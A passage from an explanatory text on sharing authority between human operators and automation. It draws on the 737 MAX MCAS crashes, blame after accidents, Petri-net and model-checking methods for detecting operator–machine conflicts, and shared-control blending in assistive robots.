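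Because Boeing expected pilots to correct the fault in time, it classed unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic". A major hazard could occur as often as once in 100,000 flight hours, while the limit for the next class up, "hazardous", was once in 10 million. Boeing also did not have to carry out the detailed fault analyses that a hazardous classification would have required. MCAS could therefore rely on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, even though the aircraft had two, with the pilots' expected reaction in effect replacing the second.

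Boeing tested the expected reaction in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots felt the nose drop and the control column get heavier, but they got none of the false warnings a faulty sensor would also have caused. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated MCAS activations and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed the crew would undo each one. Boeing had meanwhile raised the limit on each stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, out of a possible 4.2, so two uncorrected activations could tilt the stabiliser as far as it would go.

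On 29 October 2018, one of the sensors on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an approaching stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. Neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS.

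The captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, within the three seconds Boeing had allowed for a response. But pulling back did not stop MCAS, which moved the stabiliser for ten seconds before the captain used the switches to reverse it. MCAS then activated more than 20 times. The captain kept the aircraft under control, then handed it to the first officer, who did not fully reverse the stabiliser movements. The force needed on the column rose above 100 pounds, exceeding the regulatory limit of 75. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

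The FAA then added instructions for this kind of failure to the flight manual. On 10 March 2019, soon after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, one of its sensors began to read 59 degrees higher than the other, and MCAS activated. Flight data suggest that this crew did use the cutout switches. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, they seem to have switched the electric motor back on and made two brief adjustments. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

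The faulty sensor acted like the dust storm in the worked example. It triggered MCAS and also set off the false warnings that made it harder for the crews to work out what was happening. The noise of the shaking column may have drowned out the sound of the stabiliser's hand wheel turning, which could have alerted the pilots to the problem. Boeing had tested pilots' responses without these distractions, much like testing the robot's operators only in clear weather. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every warning pilots might face at the time before assuming they will respond promptly.

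### When people save the system

Accident reports can give an unfair picture of operators, because they leave out the accidents that operators prevented. Operators also adapt the system to situations its designers did not foresee, which Inagaki calls "completing the system design".

The aircraft that crashed as Lion Air flight 610 had survived the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. They had the same false warnings and knew no more about MCAS than the crew of flight 610. They took about 3 minutes 40 seconds to decide to use the cutout switches, and MCAS activated 12 times in that period. They then adjusted the stabiliser by hand and flew on to their destination. The procedure they used was for a stabiliser that moves continuously, but MCAS moved it in bursts, so they had to recognise that the procedure would still work. One advantage they had was that an engineer had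 told the captain before take-off that a sensor had just been replaced.

After landing, this crew reported the conflicting speed and altitude readings but did not mention the shaking column or the cutout switches. The airline's duty manager treated the matter as a routine fault, and the aircraft took off again the next morning. If that flight had also landed safely, few people outside the airline would have heard of the rescue. Accident statistics therefore probably undercount rescues, though this case can't show by how much. Of the three flights with this fault, one landed safely. That is too small a sample to estimate a rescue rate, but enough to show that designers cannot assume crews always succeed.

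A designer can analyse both agents in the same way and still give them different authority, because the analysis may show that one is much better at a task or much more likely to spoil it. Inagaki argues that authority should depend on the quality of the operators and the time available. An airline pilot has thorough training and may get a warning 20 to 30 seconds before hitting the ground, while a private driver has much less training and may get a collision warning only a few seconds before impact. A designer might therefore trust the pilot to respond but want the car to brake by itself. Authority may also be unequal for reasons unrelated to reliability, such as keeping an accountable person in charge of a weapon.

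Evidence of human failure does not always favour giving the machine more authority. The pilots' difficulties with MCAS were a reason to restrict MCAS, and Boeing responded to the Lion Air accident by developing a software update with additional layers of protection. Designers who know that people are likely to fail in a certain situation can often prevent the situation instead of taking away people's control.

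### Blame after an accident

After an accident, the operator's failures often get more attention than the machine's and can become the main explanation, even though designers may have given them little thought beforehand. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how an operator who had only limited control over an automated system takes most of the blame when it fails. The term compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology.

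Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A fault in the cooling system shut the reactor down automatically. A relief valve then opened as designed but jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup pumps started automatically. The control room had no direct indicator of the amount of cooling water, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They wrongly thought there was too much water and switched off the pumps still supplying it. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

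Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the organisation, but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that blaming them draws attention away from the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored persistent trouble with clogged filters. The operators had the authority to switch off the pumps but lacked the information to use it well, so in Flemisch's terms their authority exceeded their ability.

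Elish's other cases include Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, and the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The NTSB notes that French investigators found the failure messages on flight 447 did not help the crew diagnose the problem quickly. Elish chose these cases to illustrate her idea, so they do not show how often operators get more than their share of the blame. The 737 MAX is a partial counterexample. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, writes that Indonesia's final report identified Boeing as the catalyst for the accident and listed nine contributing factors.

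Similar problems arise when organisations use software to make decisions about people. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a person to the process does not in itself lead to better outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability. Two of the mistaken assumptions it lists are that the software will hand unusual cases to a person and that this person has the authority to decide them. An organisation that makes both assumptions could blame someone for a decision they never saw or had no right to change.

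Investigators who want to avoid blaming operators can also leave out what the operators did. Ethiopia's final report on flight 302 did not discuss the crew's actions. According to Flightradar24, the US and French investigation agencies agreed that MCAS had contributed to the accident, but published separate comments about this omission. The French agency particularly wanted an analysis of how the crew performed after the sensor failed and before MCAS activated. Investigators can study this without holding the crew responsible for the crash, and designers need the results because other crews may face the same combination of warnings.

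## What counts as a conflict and how it can be detected

On the two 737 MAX flights that crashed, the pilots were trying to raise the nose while MCAS kept pushing it down. This fits the definition of a conflict that Pizziol and colleagues use, in which two agents' actions tend to take the system to different states and the difference matters for safety or the mission. Each action can still make sense when considered alone. MCAS followed its program, and the pilots were trying to keep the aircraft in the air, so engineers who examined only the program or only the pilots' actions could miss the conflict.

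### Conflict instead of human error

A more traditional measure is human error, meaning the gap between what the operator does and what the task requires. *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) gives several reasons for preferring conflict as a measure. Counting errors requires a norm that states what the operator should have done, and many tasks have no written norm. Where a procedure exists, operators sometimes replace it with a safer or more effective one, and this would be counted as an error. Experts also make errors but correct most of them, and noticing their own errors can help them, for instance by making them realize that they are tired. The number of errors can therefore be a poor measure of how badly the task is going.

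A conflict requires only that two agents contradict each other, and an observer can establish that without deciding who is right. For example, the record shows that the Lion Air captain and MCAS repeatedly moved the stabiliser in opposite directions. This was a conflict regardless of whether the crew should have used the cutout switches.

This advantage has limits. Dehais and colleagues also describe conflict more broadly, as the impossibility of reaching a goal that matters, whether the cause is another agent, bad weather or a confusing display. Under that description, someone has to say which goals matter. Resolving a conflict also requires a norm. In their experiment with a ground robot, Dehais and colleagues treated operators who kept examining the target as mistaken, because the instructions were to let the robot go home when its battery was low. Without such an instruction, software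 might detect that the operator and the robot disagree, but it could not work out which should give way.

### Logical, physical and knowledge conflicts

Pizziol and colleagues distinguish three types of conflict by what makes the actions incompatible. Their examples all involve two agents flying one aircraft.

- In a logical conflict, the goals contradict each other. The aircraft is at 4,000 feet, and one agent is trying to climb to 6,000 while the other is trying to descend to 2,000.
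- In a physical conflict, the goals are compatible in principle, but there is not enough of some resource for both. One agent controls the climb and the other controls the turns, and the engines may lack the thrust for both the climb and the turn.
- In a knowledge conflict, the goals agree but the information differs. Both agents are aiming for 5,000 feet, but one has an altitude reading of 6,000 and the other a reading of 4,000, so one descends and the other climbs.

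Each type of conflict needs a different remedy. Agents with contradictory goals need a compromise, and agents short of thrust need a way to share it. The two agents with different altitude readings need to find out which reading is right, and a compromise would not help them.

The types are harder to tell apart in practice. When the ground robot heads for base and its operator keeps steering towards the target, the conflict looks physical because the steering can follow only one of them. But if the operator would let go on learning about the battery, the underlying problem is a lack of knowledge. An operator who knows about the battery and thinks the target is worth the risk has a logical conflict with the software. The joystick movements could be identical in all these cases, so software that records only commands can detect the conflict but cannot identify the right remedy.

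### The MD-88 that did not level off

Pizziol and colleagues concentrate on knowledge conflicts and model two real ones. One occurred in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Rushby (2002) gives the details in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

The MD-88's autopilot has several "pitch modes", which determine how the aircraft climbs. In vertical-speed mode it climbs at a set rate, in airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps a set speed, and in altitude-hold mode it stays level. The pilot can also arm a separate function called altitude capture, which makes the aircraft stop climbing at a chosen altitude. When the aircraft gets close to that altitude, the autopilot enters a levelling-off mode and disarms capture, because the levelling-off mode now does the job. The sequence in the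 simulator was as follows:

1. The aircraft was at 2,100 feet, with clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 as the target, which armed capture, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute.
2. Just above 4,000 feet, the captain switched from vertical-speed mode to airspeed mode. Capture stayed armed.
3. Three seconds later, the autopilot entered the levelling-off mode and disarmed capture.
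4. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. This put the autopilot back in vertical-speed mode and so ended the levelling-off mode.
5. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. The captain said "Oops, it didn't arm" and pressed the altitude-hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The captain's explanation was wrong, since capture had armed and then disarmed. In the Petri net, the transition to altitude hold at the target altitude can fire only if "capture armed" or "levelling-off mode" holds a token. The autopilot's mode change removed the token from "capture armed", and the captain's mode change removed the one from "levelling-off mode". When the aircraft reached 5,000 feet, neither place held a token, so the transition could not fire and the autopilot continued the climb.

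The only sign that capture was off was a display window that had changed from "ALT" to blank. Nobody could have reacted to that within a tenth of a second. Afterwards the captain had more time, about 14 seconds to climb the remaining 900 feet or so at 4,000 feet a minute, but a missing word is easy to overlook.

Pizziol and colleagues describe the autopilot's side of the net as blocked, meaning that no transition can fire any more. This is true only of the actions in their net, which leaves out much of the real autopilot for clarity. The captain could still level the aircraft with a button, and arming capture again would have put a token back. But the net correctly shows that the autopilot would never have levelled off without further help from the pilot.

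### The drone that skipped a waypoint

The other case involved Ressac, an unmanned helicopter belonging to Onera. In July 2011 a team was testing its planning software and did not intend to cause a surprise. The plan was to fly to waypoint alpha in phase 1, beta in phase 2 and gamma in phase 3. Two pilots ran the mission, one at a ground station and one in the field. Regulations also required a safety pilot, who could take over at any time with a switch that cut off the automation. The software received no signal from this switch.

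1. Ressac was flying itself towards alpha when it began to rain, and the safety pilot took over to land it.
2. While flying by hand, the safety pilot happened to pass over alpha. The software registered that Ressac had reached the waypoint and moved on to phase 2.
3. The software sent this information to the ground pilot's screen. Normally it would have told the team to move to phase 2 of their procedure as well, but they had stopped following the procedure when the safety pilot took over.
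4. The rain stopped, and the safety pilot handed control back. The team expected Ressac to continue to alpha, but it set off for beta.

The team began to panic and thought the machine had failed. About a dozen people were present besides the pilots, and nobody interpreted the machine's behaviour correctly.

In the Petri net, the team's token was still in phase 1 and could move to phase 2 only when the message about alpha arrived. The software had already sent that message and would not send it again, so the team's transition was dead.

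This case supports speaking of conflict rather than error, because it is hard to say who made a mistake. The safety pilot was right to take over in the rain, and the software followed its plan. The designers had allowed phase changes only during automatic flight, but the software received no signal from the switch and so could not detect that automatic flight had ended. Information was missing in both directions. A wire from the switch to the software might have prevented the episode.

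### Hidden transitions and their remedies

Ressac's move to phase 2 was in effect a hidden transition, because it changed the software's state but not the team's knowledge. The disarming of capture on the MD-88 is closer to an unseen transition, since the display did change. Pizziol and colleagues later identified three such patterns in earlier research on badly designed autopilots. An autopilot may change its own state, it may undo something the pilot has done, or a single action by the pilot may change a second setting as a side effect. If the pilot does not know about the change, each pattern leaves a dead transition in the net.

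The two repairs for Ann and Ben's door, informing the other agent and deciding jointly, may work equally well between computer programs, because the sender can check that a message has arrived and the receiver will interpret it in a fixed way. When the message goes to a person, Pizziol and colleagues represent the uncertainty with a "pseudo-firing", which puts the operator's token in several places at once. Each place stands for something the operator might now believe: the new state, the old one, or a third if they misread the message.

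The operator's next actions can narrow this down. In 2014, Pizziol and colleagues were developing a model that would take a pilot's apparently wrong action and identify which message, if missed, would make that action reasonable. For example, if the Ressac team had sent a command that made sense only in phase 1, such a model could infer that they had missed the message about alpha.

Joint decisions are more reliable because neither agent can make the change alone, although people sometimes confirm things without reading them. But joint decisions are not always possible. When an aircraft exceeds its maximum speed, existing autopilots disconnect because they cannot fly it under those conditions, so asking for the pilot's consent would be pointless. An operator who does not answer could also delay an urgent change. Ressac's change of phase was not urgent, so the software could have waited for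 the ground pilot to confirm it.

### Testing the predictions on pilots

To test whether dead transitions predict real trouble, Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot with features of several modern ones and modelled it as a Petri net. They found three transitions that could become dead. Ten general aviation pilots then faced the corresponding situations in a flight simulator.

| What the autopilot did | Pilots affected | Noticed the conflict | Resolved it |
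|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed to avoid excessive speed when the pilot had told it to level off below another aircraft | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief overspeed, while the overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off to avoid excessive speed when the pilot had told it to descend | 9 | 8 | 1 |

These figures come from the pilot-by-pilot results. The paper's text says that eight pilots, not seven, missed the first conflict.

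The pilots did badly despite thorough preparation. They knew the experiment was about unusual situations. They had a 20-minute tutorial on the autopilot, recited its logic at least twice and then spent an hour in the simulator practising recovery from all three situations. The 15-minute test flight followed. In the first conflict, the pilots who climbed too high said they had been busy entering instructions from air traffic control. In the third, all but one concluded the autopilot had broken down. If people miss or misinterpret a mode change so soon after practising it, designers should not rely much on informing them.

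The experiment is weaker evidence for the Petri net method. The researchers decided in advance that their hypothesis would hold if some pilots failed to resolve a conflict, which is an easy condition to meet. All three situations came from the method's predictions, so there was no comparison with mode changes that the method had classified as safe. Pilots might have missed some of those too. Every pilot also faced the conflicts in the same order, and the first happened during the busy period after take-off.

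The results show that a dead transition is a poor measure of danger. The net did not distinguish between the three situations, but seven of ten pilots coped with the second and only one of nine with the third. Pizziol and colleagues accept that experiments are still needed to determine how serious each conflict is.

The model also depends on human judgement. In the first situation, the autopilot signalled the change by showing the actual vertical speed in red. Pizziol and colleagues considered this display so poor that they assumed pilots would miss it. If they had assumed pilots would notice it, the pilot's token would have moved with the autopilot's and the transition would not have been dead. Most of the pilots did miss it, so the assumption was a good one, but it came from the researchers' knowledge of displays and not from the search.

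### Detecting conflicts during a mission

Searching a Petri net helps designers before a machine is in use. *Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) proposes an authority controller, a program on board the robot that checks for conflicts during the mission.

The controller starts from the robot's plan, a list of tasks produced by the planning software. Each task has preconditions (what must be true before it can start) and effects (what it changes). If an effect of one task is a precondition of a later one, the later task depends on the earlier one. The controller uses these dependencies to draw a graph in which each arrow means "needs". For instance, to reach a waypoint, the robot needs its navigation task, which in turn needs energy, a known position, the steering and a safe distance from obstacles. All of these count as resources, including the task,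 the goal and the safe distance.

In their longer French account, Mercier and colleagues distinguish three kinds of need. A task may need a resource only to start, until the task is complete, or for as long as its result must remain available. This affects what counts as a conflict, because a task that needed a resource only to start is not harmed by losing it later.

Every resource has a copy of the same small Petri net. Its tokens record whether the resource exists, whether something is using it, and how many users it has. The controller looks for two bad states:

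- a lost resource, which has disappeared while something in the plan was using it
- a resource with two users when only one can use it at a time

Because all the resources have the same net design, Mercier and colleagues could identify the bad states once and apply them to any mission. When the controller detects a bad state, it traces which parts of the plan depend on the resource. It first asks the planning software for a new plan that keeps every goal and leaves authority unchanged, which may include sending the operator a message. If there is no such plan, the software searches again, this time allowing changes to who has authority over some resources. If that also fails, it drops one or more goals.

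Mercier and colleagues illustrate this with the steering. The robot is driving itself to a waypoint when the operator moves the joystick, which creates a conflict because the steering now has two users. Since the operator has pre-emptability, the robot can keep its goal without any change in authority by waiting until the operator releases the joystick and then driving on. The controller also adds the operator's goal to the graph, but can only enter the destination as unknown.

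Next, the operator drives too close to an obstacle, so the plan loses a resource it needed, the safe distance. No plan can restore that distance in time while the operator controls the steering, so the controller changes the authority by giving the robot pre-emptability over the steering and then reducing the operator's right to access it. The robot takes the steering, moves away from the obstacle and lets the operator drive again.

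However, the operator's authority does not return to its earlier level. In this example, the robot keeps pre-emptability and the operator keeps only access. An operator who does not know this may later try the joystick while the robot is driving and find that it has no effect. Resolving the first conflict would then have caused a second, through the kind of unnoticed change that the controller is supposed to detect.

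The order of the responses also involves a value judgment. A controller that changes authority before it drops a goal could take the steering from an operator to preserve a minor goal. Taking the steering may be right when the goal is to avoid a collision but wrong when it is to photograph a second target. Mercier and colleagues left the criteria for gaining or losing authority to later research.

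In tests with people, they tried one of the controller's responses, a message that interrupts the operator's task. They had not yet tested whether the robot could adapt its plan after an unexpected takeover. The steering example therefore shows only how the controller is meant to work.

The two bad states do not exactly match the definition of conflict. If the operator takes the joystick and steers the same way as the robot, the steering has two users, but their commands do not conflict. If the battery fails while the operator is only watching, a resource is lost, again without a conflict. Both cases are false alarms, but they are useful because the robot may still need a new plan.

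Missed conflicts are more worrying. A controller of this kind would have detected no conflict when the safety pilot handed Ressac back, because the controls had one user and no resource was missing. It also could not have registered the safety pilot as a second user earlier, because the software received no signal from the switch. The MD-88 conflict would have been easier to detect. If the graph had listed altitude capture as a resource the climb needed, the controller would have registered its disappearance as a lost resource.

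### Comparing the machine with what the operator expects

Another approach is to write down what the operator expects and compare it with what the machine does. Rushby describes the autopilot as a state machine, a list of its possible states and the events that move it between them. He describes a pilot's mental model in the same way, then uses a program called Murφ to run the two together through every sequence of events. If the two ever differ, the program prints the events that led there. This is a form of model checking, which computer scientists developed mainly for hardware and communication protocols.

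For the MD-88, Rushby assumed that a pilot believes capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot disarms it. The real autopilot is set to stop at the target if capture is armed or if it is in the levelling-off mode. The two descriptions agree as long as this condition holds:

pilot expects capture = (capture is armed or the mode is levelling-off)

The program took 0.24 seconds on a 1990s computer to find the sequence that had surprised the captain. Rushby then tried a repair that Leveson and Palmer had proposed after examining the design by hand, and ran the check again after each further change.

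| Design | Events that cause a mismatch | Pilot expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Pilot arms capture; aircraft nears target; pilot selects vertical speed | Aircraft will stop at target | It climbs on |
| Capture stays armed until altitude hold begins | Pilot arms capture; pilot selects altitude hold | Capture is still armed | It is off |
| Selecting altitude hold no longer disarms capture | Pilot arms capture; aircraft nears target; pilot presses capture button again | Capture is off | Aircraft is still levelling off |
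| Capture button does nothing during levelling-off | None found | | |

The first repair therefore created a new surprise. Leveson and Palmer had not reported it, though they had warned that their solution might have side effects. The main strength of this method is that it can check every sequence again after each change. Test pilots in a simulator behave more like real pilots than a few lines of code do, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined model checking with computer simulation to get some of the benefits of both early in the design process.

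The successful result in the last row assumes the pilot knows that the capture button does nothing during levelling-off. Rushby made this change to the mental model as well as to the system, although the original mental model did not include the levelling-off mode at all. A real pilot who pressed the button without knowing it was disabled would believe that capture was off, and would be surprised. Rushby chose this repair for simplicity and said that the best solution was not obvious.

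Pizziol and colleagues object that this method requires assumptions about what is in the pilot's mind. Rushby answers that designers do not need to know what any particular pilot believes. They can take a plausible model from the training material, and if the machine departs from it, they have found something worth fixing. The two approaches are closer than the objection suggests, because the Toulouse group's nets contain a token for what the pilot knows, and the group assumes that the pilot understands the autopilot's logic and notices only some messages. The main difference is that the computer searches for a disagreement in Rushby's method and a dead transition in theirs.

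Another method assumes less about the operator. A designer can check whether two states of the machine look the same to the operator but respond differently to the same action. If they do, even an operator with a perfect memory and complete knowledge of the manual has to guess what the action will do. Rushby mentions work by Degani and Heymann on an autopilot whose displays did not give pilots enough information to predict the consequences of some actions.

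Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, found this problem in the 737 MAX. Pulling back on the control column stopped the autopilot from pushing the nose down but did not stop MCAS. Pilots who did not know which system was responsible could not predict whether pulling back would work, so behaviour that was entirely predictable to the aircraft's designers looked random from the cockpit. Barshi and colleagues suggest that a clear indication of the active system, an alert or better training could have solved this. They did the analysis after the accidents, when they knew where to look, so it does not show that designers using the method would have spotted the problem among all the aircraft's other systems.

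### Incomplete models and harmless mismatches

All these methods can find only conflicts that involve something in the model. Pizziol and colleagues say they cannot guarantee to detect every conflict. Rushby modelled whether the aircraft was near its target altitude but not its exact height or speed, because a model with too many numerical values can have more states than a computer can check. Rushby's model is detailed enough to find confusion about modes, but it would not reveal the physical conflict over engine thrust, which depends on how much thrust each agent needs.

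A model can also leave out too many restrictions. Rushby's model allows the aircraft to reach its target altitude before getting near it, which is physically impossible. For the properties he checks, if a model that allows too many sequences contains no mismatch, a more accurate one will not contain any either. However, some of the reported mismatches may be impossible in reality, so engineers have to examine them and refine the model.

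Pizziol and colleagues say that their method produces no false positives, because every conflict it detects may remain unsolved. This seems too strong. If the model leaves out an action, a transition can look dead when it isn't, as when the net for Ann and Ben's door left out Ben trying the handle. A dead transition shows only that the operator has no way out within the model, so designers still have to check whether there is one in the real system.

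Other mismatches are real but harmless. A pilot does not need to know that the autopilot has a separate levelling-off mode if the aircraft always levels off where it should. Reporting every difference between the machine and the pilot's simpler picture of it would make the important ones harder to notice. Rushby's condition avoids this by comparing only whether the aircraft will level off at the target, not the names of the modes.

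Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, who might at any moment misremember whether capture was armed, but who looked at a light showing the true setting before doing anything. The pilot's belief could be wrong for a while but was always right immediately after an action, so Rushby regarded the remaining mismatches as unimportant. But pilots can also go wrong by doing nothing. One who wrongly remembers arming capture may let the aircraft climb through its target altitude without ever looking at the light, and a check that applies only when the pilot acts will not catch this. This problem matters even more for the operator of a highly automated robot, who spends most of the time watching.

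### Controllers without explicit modes

Software that has learned to steer from examples may have no explicit modes to model. For example, a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no "levelling-off" setting that an engineer could copy into a Petri net. It may still behave in distinct ways under different conditions, and its operator may be just as surprised when it switches between them. In 2010, Mercier and colleagues doubted that a method based on learning agents was suitable for critical systems, because it is hard to validate how such agents will behave in unexpected situations.

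Designers can still put explicit modes around a learned controller, using a conventional program to determine whether the network or the operator is steering and which phase the mission is in. Engineers can check that program with any of these methods, and the Ressac and MD-88 conflicts both arose in this kind of logic. The authority controller's test for two users would also still work, because it depends on who is sending commands, not on how they chose those commands.

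The test for lost resources is harder to apply because a neural network, unlike a conventional planner, does not list what each task needs. If the network has learned to rely on the painted edge of a road, somebody has to discover this and add the edge to the graph before the controller can treat its disappearance as a conflict. Retraining may change what the network relies on without updating the graph.

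## What happens when both command the same control at once

When a program detects that two agents are commanding the same control, it still has to send the machine a single command, because the wheels can point only one way. Software can compute a weighted sum of the two commands. The operator and a motor can both push on one physical wheel or stick, whose position then becomes the command. Or the machine can obey one agent and ignore the other until control switches. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) lists switching between agents and weighted addition as the two main directions in the research.

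### Averaging the commands

Engineers call weighted addition blending. The formula is

u = a·u_h + (1 − a)·u_r

where u_h is the operator's command, u_r is the software's command, and a is the operator's weight, from 0 (software alone) to 1 (operator alone). *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) uses this formula with a constant weight to combine a joypad with an obstacle-avoidance program. Many papers give the letter to the robot's share instead, so this section converts their figures.

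Blending is most useful when the operator has the right idea but carries it out imprecisely. Suppose the ground robot is approaching an obstacle. On a scale where +1 is full left and −1 is full right, it has to steer at least 0.6 to either side to get past. The operator steers left, but only at +0.4. If the software steers left at +1 and the weights are equal, the blended command is +0.7 and the robot gets past. With the software steering this way, any operator command of +0.2 or more would be enough.

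Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, make this argument for robot arms. They also show that many older kinds of assistance are blends that use different rules to set the weight, including programs that take over near the target and artificial forces that push a robot away from obstacles. They prove that unless the software always opposes the operator directly, some command will move the robot, so the operator cannot get permanently stuck.

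Suppose the operator steers left at +1 while the software steers right at −1. Either command alone would take the robot safely past the obstacle. If the operator's command has weight a and the software's has weight 1 − a, the blended command is a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1.

| Operator's weight | Blended command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | Passes on the right |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | Collision |
| 0.5 | 0 | Collision, head-on |
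| 0.7 | +0.4 | Collision |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | Passes on the left |

Blending the two commands with any weight between 0.2 and 0.8 leads to a collision, even though each command is safe on its own. Outside that range the robot is safe because it almost entirely follows one agent's command, which makes blending hardly different from switching control between the agents.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, analyses this flaw with a similar example. He proves that blending is the best policy, judged jointly on safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator, if each agent has only one plausible path, but generally not if either has several. This is because the software selects its single best route before it takes the operator's command into account. Even if it has found a good route on the operator's side, that route is left out of the average.

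Trautman proposes that the software keep all plausible routes and choose the one that scores best for the operator and the robot together. Suppose the software rates the right-hand route at 0.6 and the left-hand route at 0.4, and estimates from the joystick input a 0.9 probability that the operator wants to go left. In a simplified version of his method, left scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and right scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the robot goes left. Trautman did no experiments for this paper.

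### Answers to the obstacle problem

The simplest answer is a collision safeguard. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) considers one in which the software ignores unsafe commands from the operator. This would not help in the obstacle example, where the operator's command is safe. The safeguard would have to check the blended command, and it would need a rule for what to do if that command is unsafe, such as stopping or obeying one agent.

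Trautman objects that a safeguard can reject good advice from the operator. He imagines a robot heading for a service lift through a crowd waiting for another lift. The operator hears the crowd's lift coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. A robot with a safeguard ignores the command and edges round the crowd, where it gets caught among people walking to their lift. Trautman's method follows the operator because the software had kept a path through the crowd as an unlikely option.

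It could not have done so if the software had ruled that path out. In another of Trautman's examples, a startled driver jerks the wheel of a self-driving car that is in no danger. The method ignores the driver because none of the software's paths crosses into oncoming traffic. That is probably the right result, but it means that the operator can only choose among paths the software already treats as possible. The method is a better way of combining two inputs, but it does not give the operator a right to override the software.

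Another approach keeps the average but has the software account for it when choosing a command. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) does this, with a wheelchair as its test case. The software looks for a strategy that meets the safety requirements after blending, without discarding too much of what the user chose. In the obstacle example with equal weights, the operator's +1 contributes 0.5, so the software has to command at least +0.2 to reach 0.6. The guarantee depends on a good model of what the operator will do, and it no longer applies if the operator changes direction unexpectedly.

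Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) accept Trautman's criticism in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, even though one of them, Srinivasa, helped to make the case for blending. They say blending remains popular because it is simple, quick to compute and works well in tests. Their replacement chooses the robot's action after seeing the user's, and looks for one that helps with every goal the user might have.

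Javdani and colleagues tested their system on a robot arm that feeds people. A blending system waited until it was confident which bite of food the user wanted, so it helped for only 31% of the time on average and took 29.4 seconds to start. The new system turned the fork the right way and moved towards all the bites at once. Users got their food faster, moved the joystick less, and preferred the new system. In a simpler grasping task they were also faster, but had no clear preference. Heading for the middle of several goals is fine here because nothing dangerous lies between the pieces of food. Javdani and colleagues also assume that users do not change their goal halfway.

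### Setting the weight from uncertainty

Most designers who keep blending the two commands let the weight given to each vary. Dragan and Srinivasa tested how strongly a robot arm should help by asking eight people to grasp one of two objects with it. A "timid" version increased its help as it became more confident about the target but never took over completely. An "aggressive" version took over once its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers made the robot wrong about the target in half the tasks.

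A wrong prediction added about 30 seconds to a task, and the timid version was clearly better in those cases. When the prediction was correct and the task was hard, every user was faster with the aggressive version. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help saves time overall if the robot is wrong less than 16% of the time. That figure is rough because the study had eight users, but it supports their view that the weight should depend on how likely the software is to be right. They conclude that the weight should also depend on how easy the task is for the user. Their later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), adds the characteristics of the individual user.

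Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, set the weight from uncertainty about what the operator wants. Their software uses joystick movements and eye tracking to give each object in a box a probability of being the target. The operator's weight is the normalised entropy of these probabilities:

a = −Σ bᵢ log bᵢ / log n

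where bᵢ is the probability of object i and n is the number of objects. The weight is 1 when all objects are equally likely and 0 when the software is certain. With six objects, one of them at 90% and the others at 2% each, it comes to about 0.27.

The software then searches for the motion that best fits both the operator's command and the likely targets, while keeping away from obstacles. Because it checks the resulting motion, it avoids the crude form of the obstacle problem, but a milder form remains. If two of the six objects each have a 50% chance of being the target, the operator's command has a weight of only 0.39, and the software's part of the calculation pulls the gripper towards the midpoint between the two objects. The operator's next glance or movement would normally break the tie.

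In a test with 20 people, this system took 4.4 seconds on average to pick up an object. A system that left the operator in full control until the gripper came near a target known in advance took 11.2 seconds, and one that weighted the targets by distance took 24.7. The researchers set the order in which participants picked up the objects, so the test did not show what happens when somebody changes their mind after the software's confidence in a target is high.

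Participants rated their sense of control 5.65 out of 7 with the new system and 5.80 with the one that left them in control until the end, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the software's average share of control was about two thirds in the new system and under a quarter in the other. Dragan and Srinivasa also saw users follow the robot's movements without realising that they were not in control. People seem to feel in control when the robot does what they want, so such ratings are poor evidence of whose commands would prevail if they and the robot disagreed.

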